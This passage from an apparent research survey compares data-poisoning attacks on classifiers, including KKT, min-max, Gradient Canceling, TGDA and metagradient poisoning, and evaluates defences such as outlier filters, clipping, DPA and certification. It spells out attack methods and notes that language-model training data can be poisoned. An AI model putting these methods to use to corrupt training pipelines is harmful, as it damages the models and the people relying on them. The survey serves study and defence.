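Of the four attacks compared, all but the influence attack need a target model: the KKT attack, the min-max attack and the 2021 attack by Suya and colleagues. Their results come from the best of a wide range of adaptive flipped-label targets. All four attacks did about equally well on most datasets, but the best result varied more than tenfold between datasets.

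Someone attacking MNIST 1-7 at a 3% ratio therefore gained little even from a wide search over targets. But every target in that search came from flipped labels, and the influence attack can get stuck in local optima. The agreement between the attacks is therefore only weak evidence that they were near the maximum.

The attacks on Enron clearly weren't optimal, since several did less damage as the poison ratio rose. That can't happen to an optimal attack, because an attacker can always add the extra points as copies of the existing mixture of clean and poisoned data, which leaves the trained model unchanged. The attacks already do great damage on Enron, but a better search, including a better choice of target, could probably do more.

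### Targets that a filter puts out of reach

A defender can shrink the admissible set by filtering. Suya and colleagues tested the two distance filters together, at a poison ratio of 10% for MNIST 1-7 and 3% for the other datasets. The increase in error fell from 7.7 points to 1.0 on MNIST 1-7, from 31.9 to 25.6 on Enron, and by about half on Dogfish. The filters hardly changed the ratio of separation to spread, but they roughly doubled the ratio of separation to size on MNIST 1-7 and raised it about elevenfold on Enron. Enron was still vulnerable, presumably because its classes still overlap.

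Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their recipe for targets does not account for defences. The target depends on the clean data and the flipped labels, so it is the same whether or not the victim filters the data. A filter changes only the poison that the attacker may use to reach it. For instance, if a filter reduces the maximum length of an admissible image from 28 to 10, the longest vector that a 3% poisoning ratio can offset shrinks from 0.84 to 0.30.

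The recipe's flipped examples may also fail the filter. In well-separated data, a flipped example tends to lie near the average of its original class and far from that of its new one, so a distance filter is likely to remove it. Where the classes overlap, more flipped examples pass. An attacker could flip only examples that would pass, which would at least give a target that some admissible data can produce.

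The five filters that Koh and colleagues studied varied greatly in usefulness. The filter on distance from the class average was essential, because without it a single extreme point could change the model arbitrarily. The filter along the line between the class averages reduced the error caused by the influence attack by a few percentage points on every dataset. The nearest-neighbour filter and the one based on a low-dimensional space added nothing, because an attacker can get past both by putting many points in the same place.

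A loss filter depends on the trained model, so the attacker uses the target to predict which points the filter will remove. Limiting the poison's loss under the current model at each step would not work as well, because the poison could never move the model far.

This prediction is only as good as the attack. For a poisoned point $x$, the hinge losses under the induced model and the target differ by at most

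$$\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert.$$

Suppose the point has length 10, the target and induced models are 0.2 apart, and the attacker limits the point's loss under the target to 0.25. The point's loss under the induced model could then be as high as 2.25, and the filter might remove it. Aiming for an unreachable target is therefore riskier against a victim who filters on loss. A stricter limit reduces the risk but leaves the attacker fewer points to choose from.

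### Why stronger regularisation can help the attacker

In the Enron tests by Koh and colleagues, stronger regularisation generally raised test error when the victim filtered on distance from the class average. This happened even though regularisation reduces the influence of any single example, which makes it seem like a natural defence. The filter doesn't depend on the trained model, so the same poison reached training each time, and the rise in error must come from how the model fits that poison.

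A heavily regularised model has less freedom to fit both the poison and the clean data. With extreme regularisation, the SVM's weights are so small that every margin is below 1, and they point along the average of $yx$ over the training data. Suppose that average is 1 for some feature in the clean data, and each poisoned point contributes $-40$. A 3% poisoning ratio then changes the sum from $1$ to $1-1.2=-0.2$, which gives the weight on that feature the wrong sign.

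Changing the regularisation strength had mixed results when the victim filtered on loss. A different regulariser gives a different model, so poison that fitted the expected model well may have a high loss under the new one. Stronger regularisation could therefore make this filter more effective, although the min-max attack at first did more damage as the strength increased. Koh and colleagues suggest that defenders might use less regularisation than they otherwise would. However, they kept the poison fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how the strengths compare when the attacker knows which one the victim uses. Suya and colleagues report that their conclusions didn't depend on the regulariser's strength.

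### Removing outliers and clipping features

Lu and colleagues tested defences against Gradient Canceling on all ten MNIST digits, using corrupted-weight targets. Sever, the strongest of the three filtering or training defences they compared, gives each example an outlier score based on its loss gradient and removes the highest-scoring examples, in this case as many as the attacker had added. Lu and colleagues also clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean data. They present clipping as a way for the attacker to avoid detection, but a defender could impose the same limit by rejecting images with pixel values outside that range.

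The table shows the points of accuracy lost.

| Model | Poison ratio | Undefended | Sever | Clipped | Clipped, then Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| Three-layer network | 3% | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Three-layer network | 10% | 9.77 | 7.66 | 5.10 | 4.46 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
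| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |

(Their main results give 22.97 points for the first undefended figure.)

At a 3% ratio, Sever and clipping were about equally effective. At 10%, Sever recovered only four of the 63.83 points that logistic regression had lost, while clipping recovered 37. Sever must have left much of the poison in place and removed clean examples instead. Neither of the other two defences recovered more than one point in any test. One removes examples according to their estimated influence on the model, and the other trains on randomly perturbed copies of the data.

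A range check would therefore be an easy defence against this attack, although Lu and colleagues chose these targets without considering either defence.

### Splitting the training data

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) divides the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. Each poisoned point falls into one part, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the leading class to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the prediction cannot change if the lead is more than twice the number of poisoned points. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves similar guarantees for classifiers trained on random samples of the data.

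Lu and colleagues tested DPA on MNIST at a 0.8% ratio, which is at most 480 poisoned images. A prediction is then always safe if it leads by more than 960 votes. With 1,200 classifiers, that lead requires near-unanimity. It is easier to get with 3,000, but each classifier then trains on at most 20 images.

They report how much accuracy Gradient Canceling removes with and without DPA. Subtracting those losses from the corresponding clean accuracy gives the accuracy that the victim would actually get:

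| Model | No defence: clean | No defence: poisoned | 1,200 parts: clean | 1,200 parts: poisoned | 3,000 parts: clean | 3,000 parts: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 84.10% | 91.33% | 86.65% | 89.97% | 85.76% |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 95.79% | 94.65% | 93.36% | 92.37% | 91.20% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 96.36% | 95.53% | 93.87% | 93.15% | 91.63% |

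DPA reduced the damage from poisoning by 40% to 50%, but only logistic regression was more accurate with DPA than without it. Splitting the data lowered both networks' accuracy by more than the attack did.

The attacker chose one target weight vector for a model trained on all the data, but DPA trains thousands of classifiers on separate parts of the data and has them vote. An attacker who knew about the partition would instead try to change as many close votes as possible, which might require a different target for each part. The test therefore shows how DPA handles poison designed for a single model.

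Its guarantees can be very cautious. Suya and colleagues point out that an improved version with 500 parts cannot guarantee any correct predictions on CIFAR-10 at a 0.5% poisoning ratio. The best attack they cite still left accuracy at 81% with a 3% ratio and ordinary training.

Researchers have since extended certificates to ordinary training procedures. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the effect of any attack, including backdoor attacks, on models trained by gradient descent. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* goes further with a sound and complete method, which certifies a model if and only if no allowed attack could break it. Where such a method is feasible, it would remove the kind of gap that remains on unfiltered MNIST 1-7, where attacks have reached 3.6% error and the older bound permits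 20.1%.

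## Attacks that maximise error without a target (2022–2026)

An attacker who could search perfectly over poisoned datasets wouldn't need a target. Any model reached by aiming at a target comes from training on some admissible poisoned dataset, and a direct attack searches over all such datasets, so the best direct attack does at least as much damage as the best attack with a target. A target can help only when the direct search is too slow or settles on a poor solution. The attack that beat min-max on MNIST 1-7 was compared with direct attacks that either searched badly or maximised a substitute for test loss. Newer direct attacks search better, and one did far more damage than an attack with a corrupted-weight target.

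### Attacker as leader, learner as follower

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poisoned data $D_p$, and the learner responds by training on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker wants the trained model to have a high loss $L_v$ on separate validation data.

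Because the poison affects $L_v$ only through the trained weights $w$, the attacker needs the total derivative, which takes that effect into account. If $f$ is the learner's training loss, the total derivative is

$$\frac{dL_v}{dD_p}=-\,\nabla_{D_p w}f\;\bigl(\nabla^2_{ww}f\bigr)^{-1}\,\nabla_w L_v.$$

The last factor is the effect of the weights on validation loss. The other two give the effect of the poison on the weights. The poison changes the training gradient, and the weights shift until that gradient is zero again. The influence attack by Koh and colleagues uses the same idea. Lu and colleagues avoid inverting the large matrix in the middle by using conjugate gradient, an iterative method that only multiplies the matrix by vectors.

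Their attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), alternates one gradient ascent step for the attacker with 20 training steps for the learner. The attacker adjusts the weights of a second neural network, the generator, rather than each poisoned image separately. The generator takes training images and their labels and produces poisoned images with the same labels. It first learns to reproduce ordinary images, so the poison starts out looking normal. It produces all the poison at once, so a higher poison ratio doesn't make the attack slower.

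The table shows the points of accuracy lost on all ten MNIST digits at a 3% poison ratio. A negative figure means accuracy rose. The attack's running time, in hours, is in brackets. Back-gradient is an older attack that differentiates through a limited number of training steps.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 0.01 (0) |
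| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7) | −0.03 (13) | −0.42 (63) |
| Min-max, improved | 2.79 (19) | 0.22 (73) | 0.06 (246) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27) | 0.37 (239) | 0.09 (2,153) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1) | 1.50 (15) | 1.11 (75) |

TGDA was the only attack in this comparison that noticeably damaged the networks. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.95% to 89.41%, which took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

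When Lu and colleagues added as many images with flipped labels as there were clean images, the three-layer network lost only 0.1 points of accuracy and the convolutional network lost 0.07. Models trained this way are hardly worse than the clean ones, so there would be little point in using them as targets.

### Why TGDA did so little damage

At the same poisoning ratio, Gradient Canceling with corrupted-weight targets did two to five times as much damage as TGDA to the three MNIST models, even with the poisoned images clipped to the normal pixel range. TGDA's effect was therefore small at least partly because it failed to find more harmful poison.

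TGDA's own results also suggest this. Poison that Lu and colleagues built against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poison built against logistic regression itself. The same type of generator could evidently produce a more damaging dataset than the one found by the search against logistic regression.

Gradient matching, a simpler direct attack, also did better. It keeps the model fixed at its clean weights and builds poison whose gradient encourages wrong predictions, without modelling how the model will change during retraining. In Lu and colleagues' 2023 experiments, at a 3% poisoning ratio, it did more damage than TGDA to all five models tested, including 2.01 points against 1.11 on the convolutional network and 6.01 against 5.54 on ResNet-18.

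Taking 20 attacker steps for each learner step, instead of one attacker step for every 20 learner steps, required ten times the computation but raised TGDA's damage to logistic regression only from 2.79 to 3.06 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that the generator may also limit the attack because it may not be expressive enough to produce very strong poison against neural networks. Skipping the generator's initial training weakened the attack, reducing the damage to between 0.26 and 0.57 points.

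Another possible cause is the derivative, which describes how a fully trained model at a well-behaved minimum would respond to small changes in the data. A network after 20 more training steps may be far from such a minimum.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues avoid that assumption by differentiating through every step of training. They call the result a metagradient. Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps, meaning the weights and anything else the optimiser keeps track of, and let $h_t$ be the update that turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$. After $T$ steps, the metagradient is

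$$\frac{dL_v(s_T)}{dD_p}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial L_v(s_T)}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},D_p)}{\partial D_p}.$$

Each term is the poison's effect on the final loss through one training step. The calculation works backwards from the last step and needs every intermediate state, but storing them all would take too much memory for a large model. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the rest. For $T$ steps, it stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states, where the user chooses $k$, and runs training $1+\log_k T$ times. With 1,024 steps and $k=2$, that is roughly 20 stored states and 11 training runs.

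An exact derivative can still be a poor guide if the final loss changes erratically as the data change. With standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite or unhelpful. Engstrom and colleagues made training smoother by changing the network. For example, they averaged neighbouring values where the network had taken their maximum, and scaled down its final outputs.

The poisoning attack starts from ordinary training images and repeats these steps:

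1. Train a new network from random initial weights on a reshuffled dataset that includes the current poison.
2. Compute the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images.
3. Move every pixel and label value of the poison a small step in the direction that raises this loss.
4. Bring the pixels back into the permitted range and the labels back to valid probabilities.

Each round uses new initial weights and a new data order, so the attack can't rely on poison that works for only one random seed. A target for a neural network, by contrast, is a single weight vector that a victim with a different seed might never approach.

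### The comparison with Gradient Canceling

Engstrom and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a small image classifier. They used 40,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could replace 1,000 training images, which is 2.5% of the training data and gives a poison ratio (poisoned to clean images) of about 2.6%.

The attack lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, while Gradient Canceling lowered it by less than one percentage point in the same setting. A single-layer network trained on the clean data reaches 83%, so the attack reduced accuracy by more than using a deeper network had raised it.

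The victim in this test used the smoother training procedure, which a real attacker couldn't impose. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a victim on the same poison with a standard procedure, accuracy still fell by 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, even though they hadn't used that procedure when crafting the poison.

The result for Gradient Canceling is harder to interpret because it depends on the target model. Engstrom and colleagues note that attackers often make such targets by corrupting the clean weights, but they don't report how large the corruption was, how accurate the target was, or whether they tried other sizes or smaller weights. They give no indication that they tuned the target.

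They explain why their figure is so much lower than the 13.73 points that Lu and colleagues reported for ResNet-18 at a 3% ratio. They required valid pixel values and the earlier experiment did not, which probably explains part of the difference. On MNIST, however, clipping removed 38% to 58% of the damage, and a similar reduction here would leave a loss of about 6 to 8 points. Clipping may matter more on CIFAR-10, or the target may have suited this network poorly. Replacing images instead of adding them shouldn't have weakened the attack, since Lu and colleagues found that replacement did slightly more damage on MNIST (23.10 points against 22.97 for logistic regression).

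The two attacks may also have differed in what they could change. The metagradient attack could change labels as well as pixels, whereas Lu and colleagues changed only the features in their Gradient Canceling experiments. Engstrom and colleagues don't say which version they ran.

A better target would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it, though gains on MNIST are only a rough guide to CIFAR-10. On MNIST, halving the target's weights less than doubled the damage. Replacing TGDA's models with corrupted weights as targets multiplied the damage by up to ten at a 3% ratio, close to the one used here, but the baseline here probably used corrupted weights already. Even a tenfold increase in the baseline's loss of under one point would leave it below 10 points, compared with 14 for the metagradient attack.

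The pixel limit may be the main reason direct optimisation did better. The metagradient attack searches for the most harmful model that permitted images can produce. An attacker who creates a target by corrupting weights does so before considering the limit, and may choose a model that only images outside the limit could produce.

### What a target still offers

The clearest advantage of having a target is that the attack needs less computation. Gradient Canceling builds its poison without retraining the victim. A metagradient step requires several training runs, plus a backward pass through a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Metagradient steps must also run one after another, whereas an attacker could try many targets in parallel. Engstrom and colleagues compare the damage the two attacks do but not the computation they use, so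 it isn't clear how many targets an attacker could have tried with the computation the metagradient attack used.

An attacker can also test a target before building any poison. Xu and colleagues calculated nine reachability thresholds for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in about 30 seconds, while training a model from scratch for one of their attack experiments took up to an hour and 40 minutes. Direct attacks have no equivalent test, so the attacker has to run one to find out how well it works. However, the test's advantage is limited because targets that failed it have still led to useful attacks.

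By changing only the target, an attacker can also use the same poisoning method to cause errors everywhere, cause errors on one group, or make a model ignore one feature. With direct optimisation, the attacker can instead replace validation loss with any other differentiable measure. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to choose training data and learning rates as well as to poison models.

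With direct optimisation, the attacker does not have to guess which bad model to target. In experiments that changed only the target model, the damage varied several-fold. However, the attacker must be able to differentiate through the training procedure, and for metagradients the procedure must also be smooth enough to give useful derivatives.

### Turning a direct attack's result into a target

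The two approaches can work together. Lu and colleagues (2023) propose using a target-based attack as a "distillation device". The attacker first runs any poisoning attack and takes the resulting model as a target. The reachability threshold then roughly indicates how many poisoned points the original attack wasted, and the attacker uses Gradient Canceling to look for a smaller or more effective set. Suya and colleagues had already done something similar by reproducing a label-flipping attack with fewer points.

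Lu and colleagues tried this with the models that TGDA produced on MNIST at a 100% ratio. The table gives the points of accuracy lost.

| Model | TGDA, 100% poison (the target) | Gradient Canceling, 10% poison | Gradient Canceling, 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.97 | 3.39 | 5.53 |
| Three-layer network | 5.49 | 1.55 | 4.99 |
| Convolutional network | 4.76 | 2.10 | 4.68 |

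With as much poison as the original attack, Gradient Canceling came close to the target's damage on both networks but fell well short on logistic regression, where it needed a 233% ratio to reach 8.35 points. At 10%, a fairer comparison is with TGDA run at that ratio from the start, which did 4.01 points of damage to logistic regression and 1.31 to the convolutional network. Distillation therefore helped on the convolutional network but not on logistic regression.

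Lu and colleagues take these results as evidence that Gradient Canceling can reproduce targets from any source. The results don't yet show that distillation greatly reduces the number of poisoned points needed. The strongest evidence for a reduction is the convolutional network's reported threshold of 49%, which suggests that TGDA used about twice as much poison as necessary, but Lu and colleagues give no result at that ratio.

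A model produced by the metagradient attack would be a more interesting target, because it has much higher error and valid images can produce it at a ratio of about 2.6%. Giving Gradient Canceling this target at the same ratio would help show why the baseline did so badly. If the damage rose to nearly 14 points, the original target was probably the cause. If it stayed low, the cause would more likely be how Gradient Canceling builds poison for networks, or the zero-gradient condition itself, since a network trained for a fixed number of epochs needn't have a zero gradient. Engstrom and colleagues don't report this experiment.

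### Using target parameters to measure difficulty

Xu and colleagues use target parameters to predict how hard it is to make a model misclassify a particular test image, without trying to reach those parameters. Success varies widely between images. Of 900 gradient-matching attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 plane photos, 59% succeeded in all eight trials and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their trials.

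Their measure, the poisoning distance, is the smallest single step that changes the clean model's prediction to a chosen wrong class $y_p$:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\;\text{the model with weights }\theta_c-\eta g\text{ predicts }y_p\}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the test image when its label is $y_p$. A binary search finds $\delta$, which takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong classes. Despite its name, $\delta$ is a step size, not a length. The weights move a distance of $\delta\lVert g\rVert$, so a $\delta$ of 0.1 moves them 0.5 if the gradient has length 5 and 2 if it has length 20.

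Xu and colleagues compared $\delta$ with the success rate of gradient-matching attacks that altered 1% of the training images. For eight of the ten true classes, the average $\delta$ was larger for the wrong class that was hardest to induce than for the easiest one. For ships, the hardest class had an average $\delta$ of 0.119 and a success rate of 67%, compared with 0.085 and 93% for the easiest. Cats and horses were the exceptions. For horses, the easiest class had the larger $\delta$, 0.137 against 0.106. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.03 and 0.05, larger than most of these differences, so $\delta$ is more informative about averages than about individual images.

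They also tried a measure that doesn't depend on a target, the share of training epochs in which clean models classify the image correctly. Attacks on plane images succeeded 47% of the time for the images with the highest scores and 94% for those with the lowest. Computing this score requires many clean training runs (100 on CIFAR-10), and the score is the same for every wrong class. Among images with similar scores, ranking by $\delta$ or by the reachability threshold separated easy cases from hard ones more clearly.

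Ranking indiscriminate targets by distance in the same way would be risky, since TGDA moved the weights of logistic regression a long way without doing much damage. The direct change that produces one wrong prediction is more specific, which may be why its size is informative.

### Recent attacks and language models

Direct optimisation has also spread to regression. The attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) replaces some training examples with poison, trains the model for a fixed number of steps, and changes the poison's features and target values in the direction that raises the attacker's objective. It then repeats the process from newly initialised weights. In least-squares regression, an attacker can reach any target model if the features are unlimited, so avoiding unreachable targets can't be the reason to optimise directly. The reason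 may be that the attacker can build limits on the poison into the search.

Other work exploits the course of training, which the zero-gradient condition ignores. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) lowered accuracy on MNIST after one epoch from 92.96% to 91.95% by choosing which 75 examples the network saw first, without changing any images or labels. An attack that considers only where training could stop could not distinguish the two orders. The paper also reports that specially constructed samples caused substantial accuracy losses that lasted through five epochs, even when the attacker did not control the order.

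Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that systematic research on poisoning language models was still limited, even though attackers can poison the data used in pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training. Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters and used them to select fine-tuning data for the language model Gemma-2B, but their poisoning experiment covered only images.

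None of the experiments described here compares metagradient poisoning with Gradient Canceling across a range of target models. Engstrom and colleagues report one result for Gradient Canceling, and the 2023 comparison between corrupted weights and TGDA's models as targets predates metagradient poisoning.
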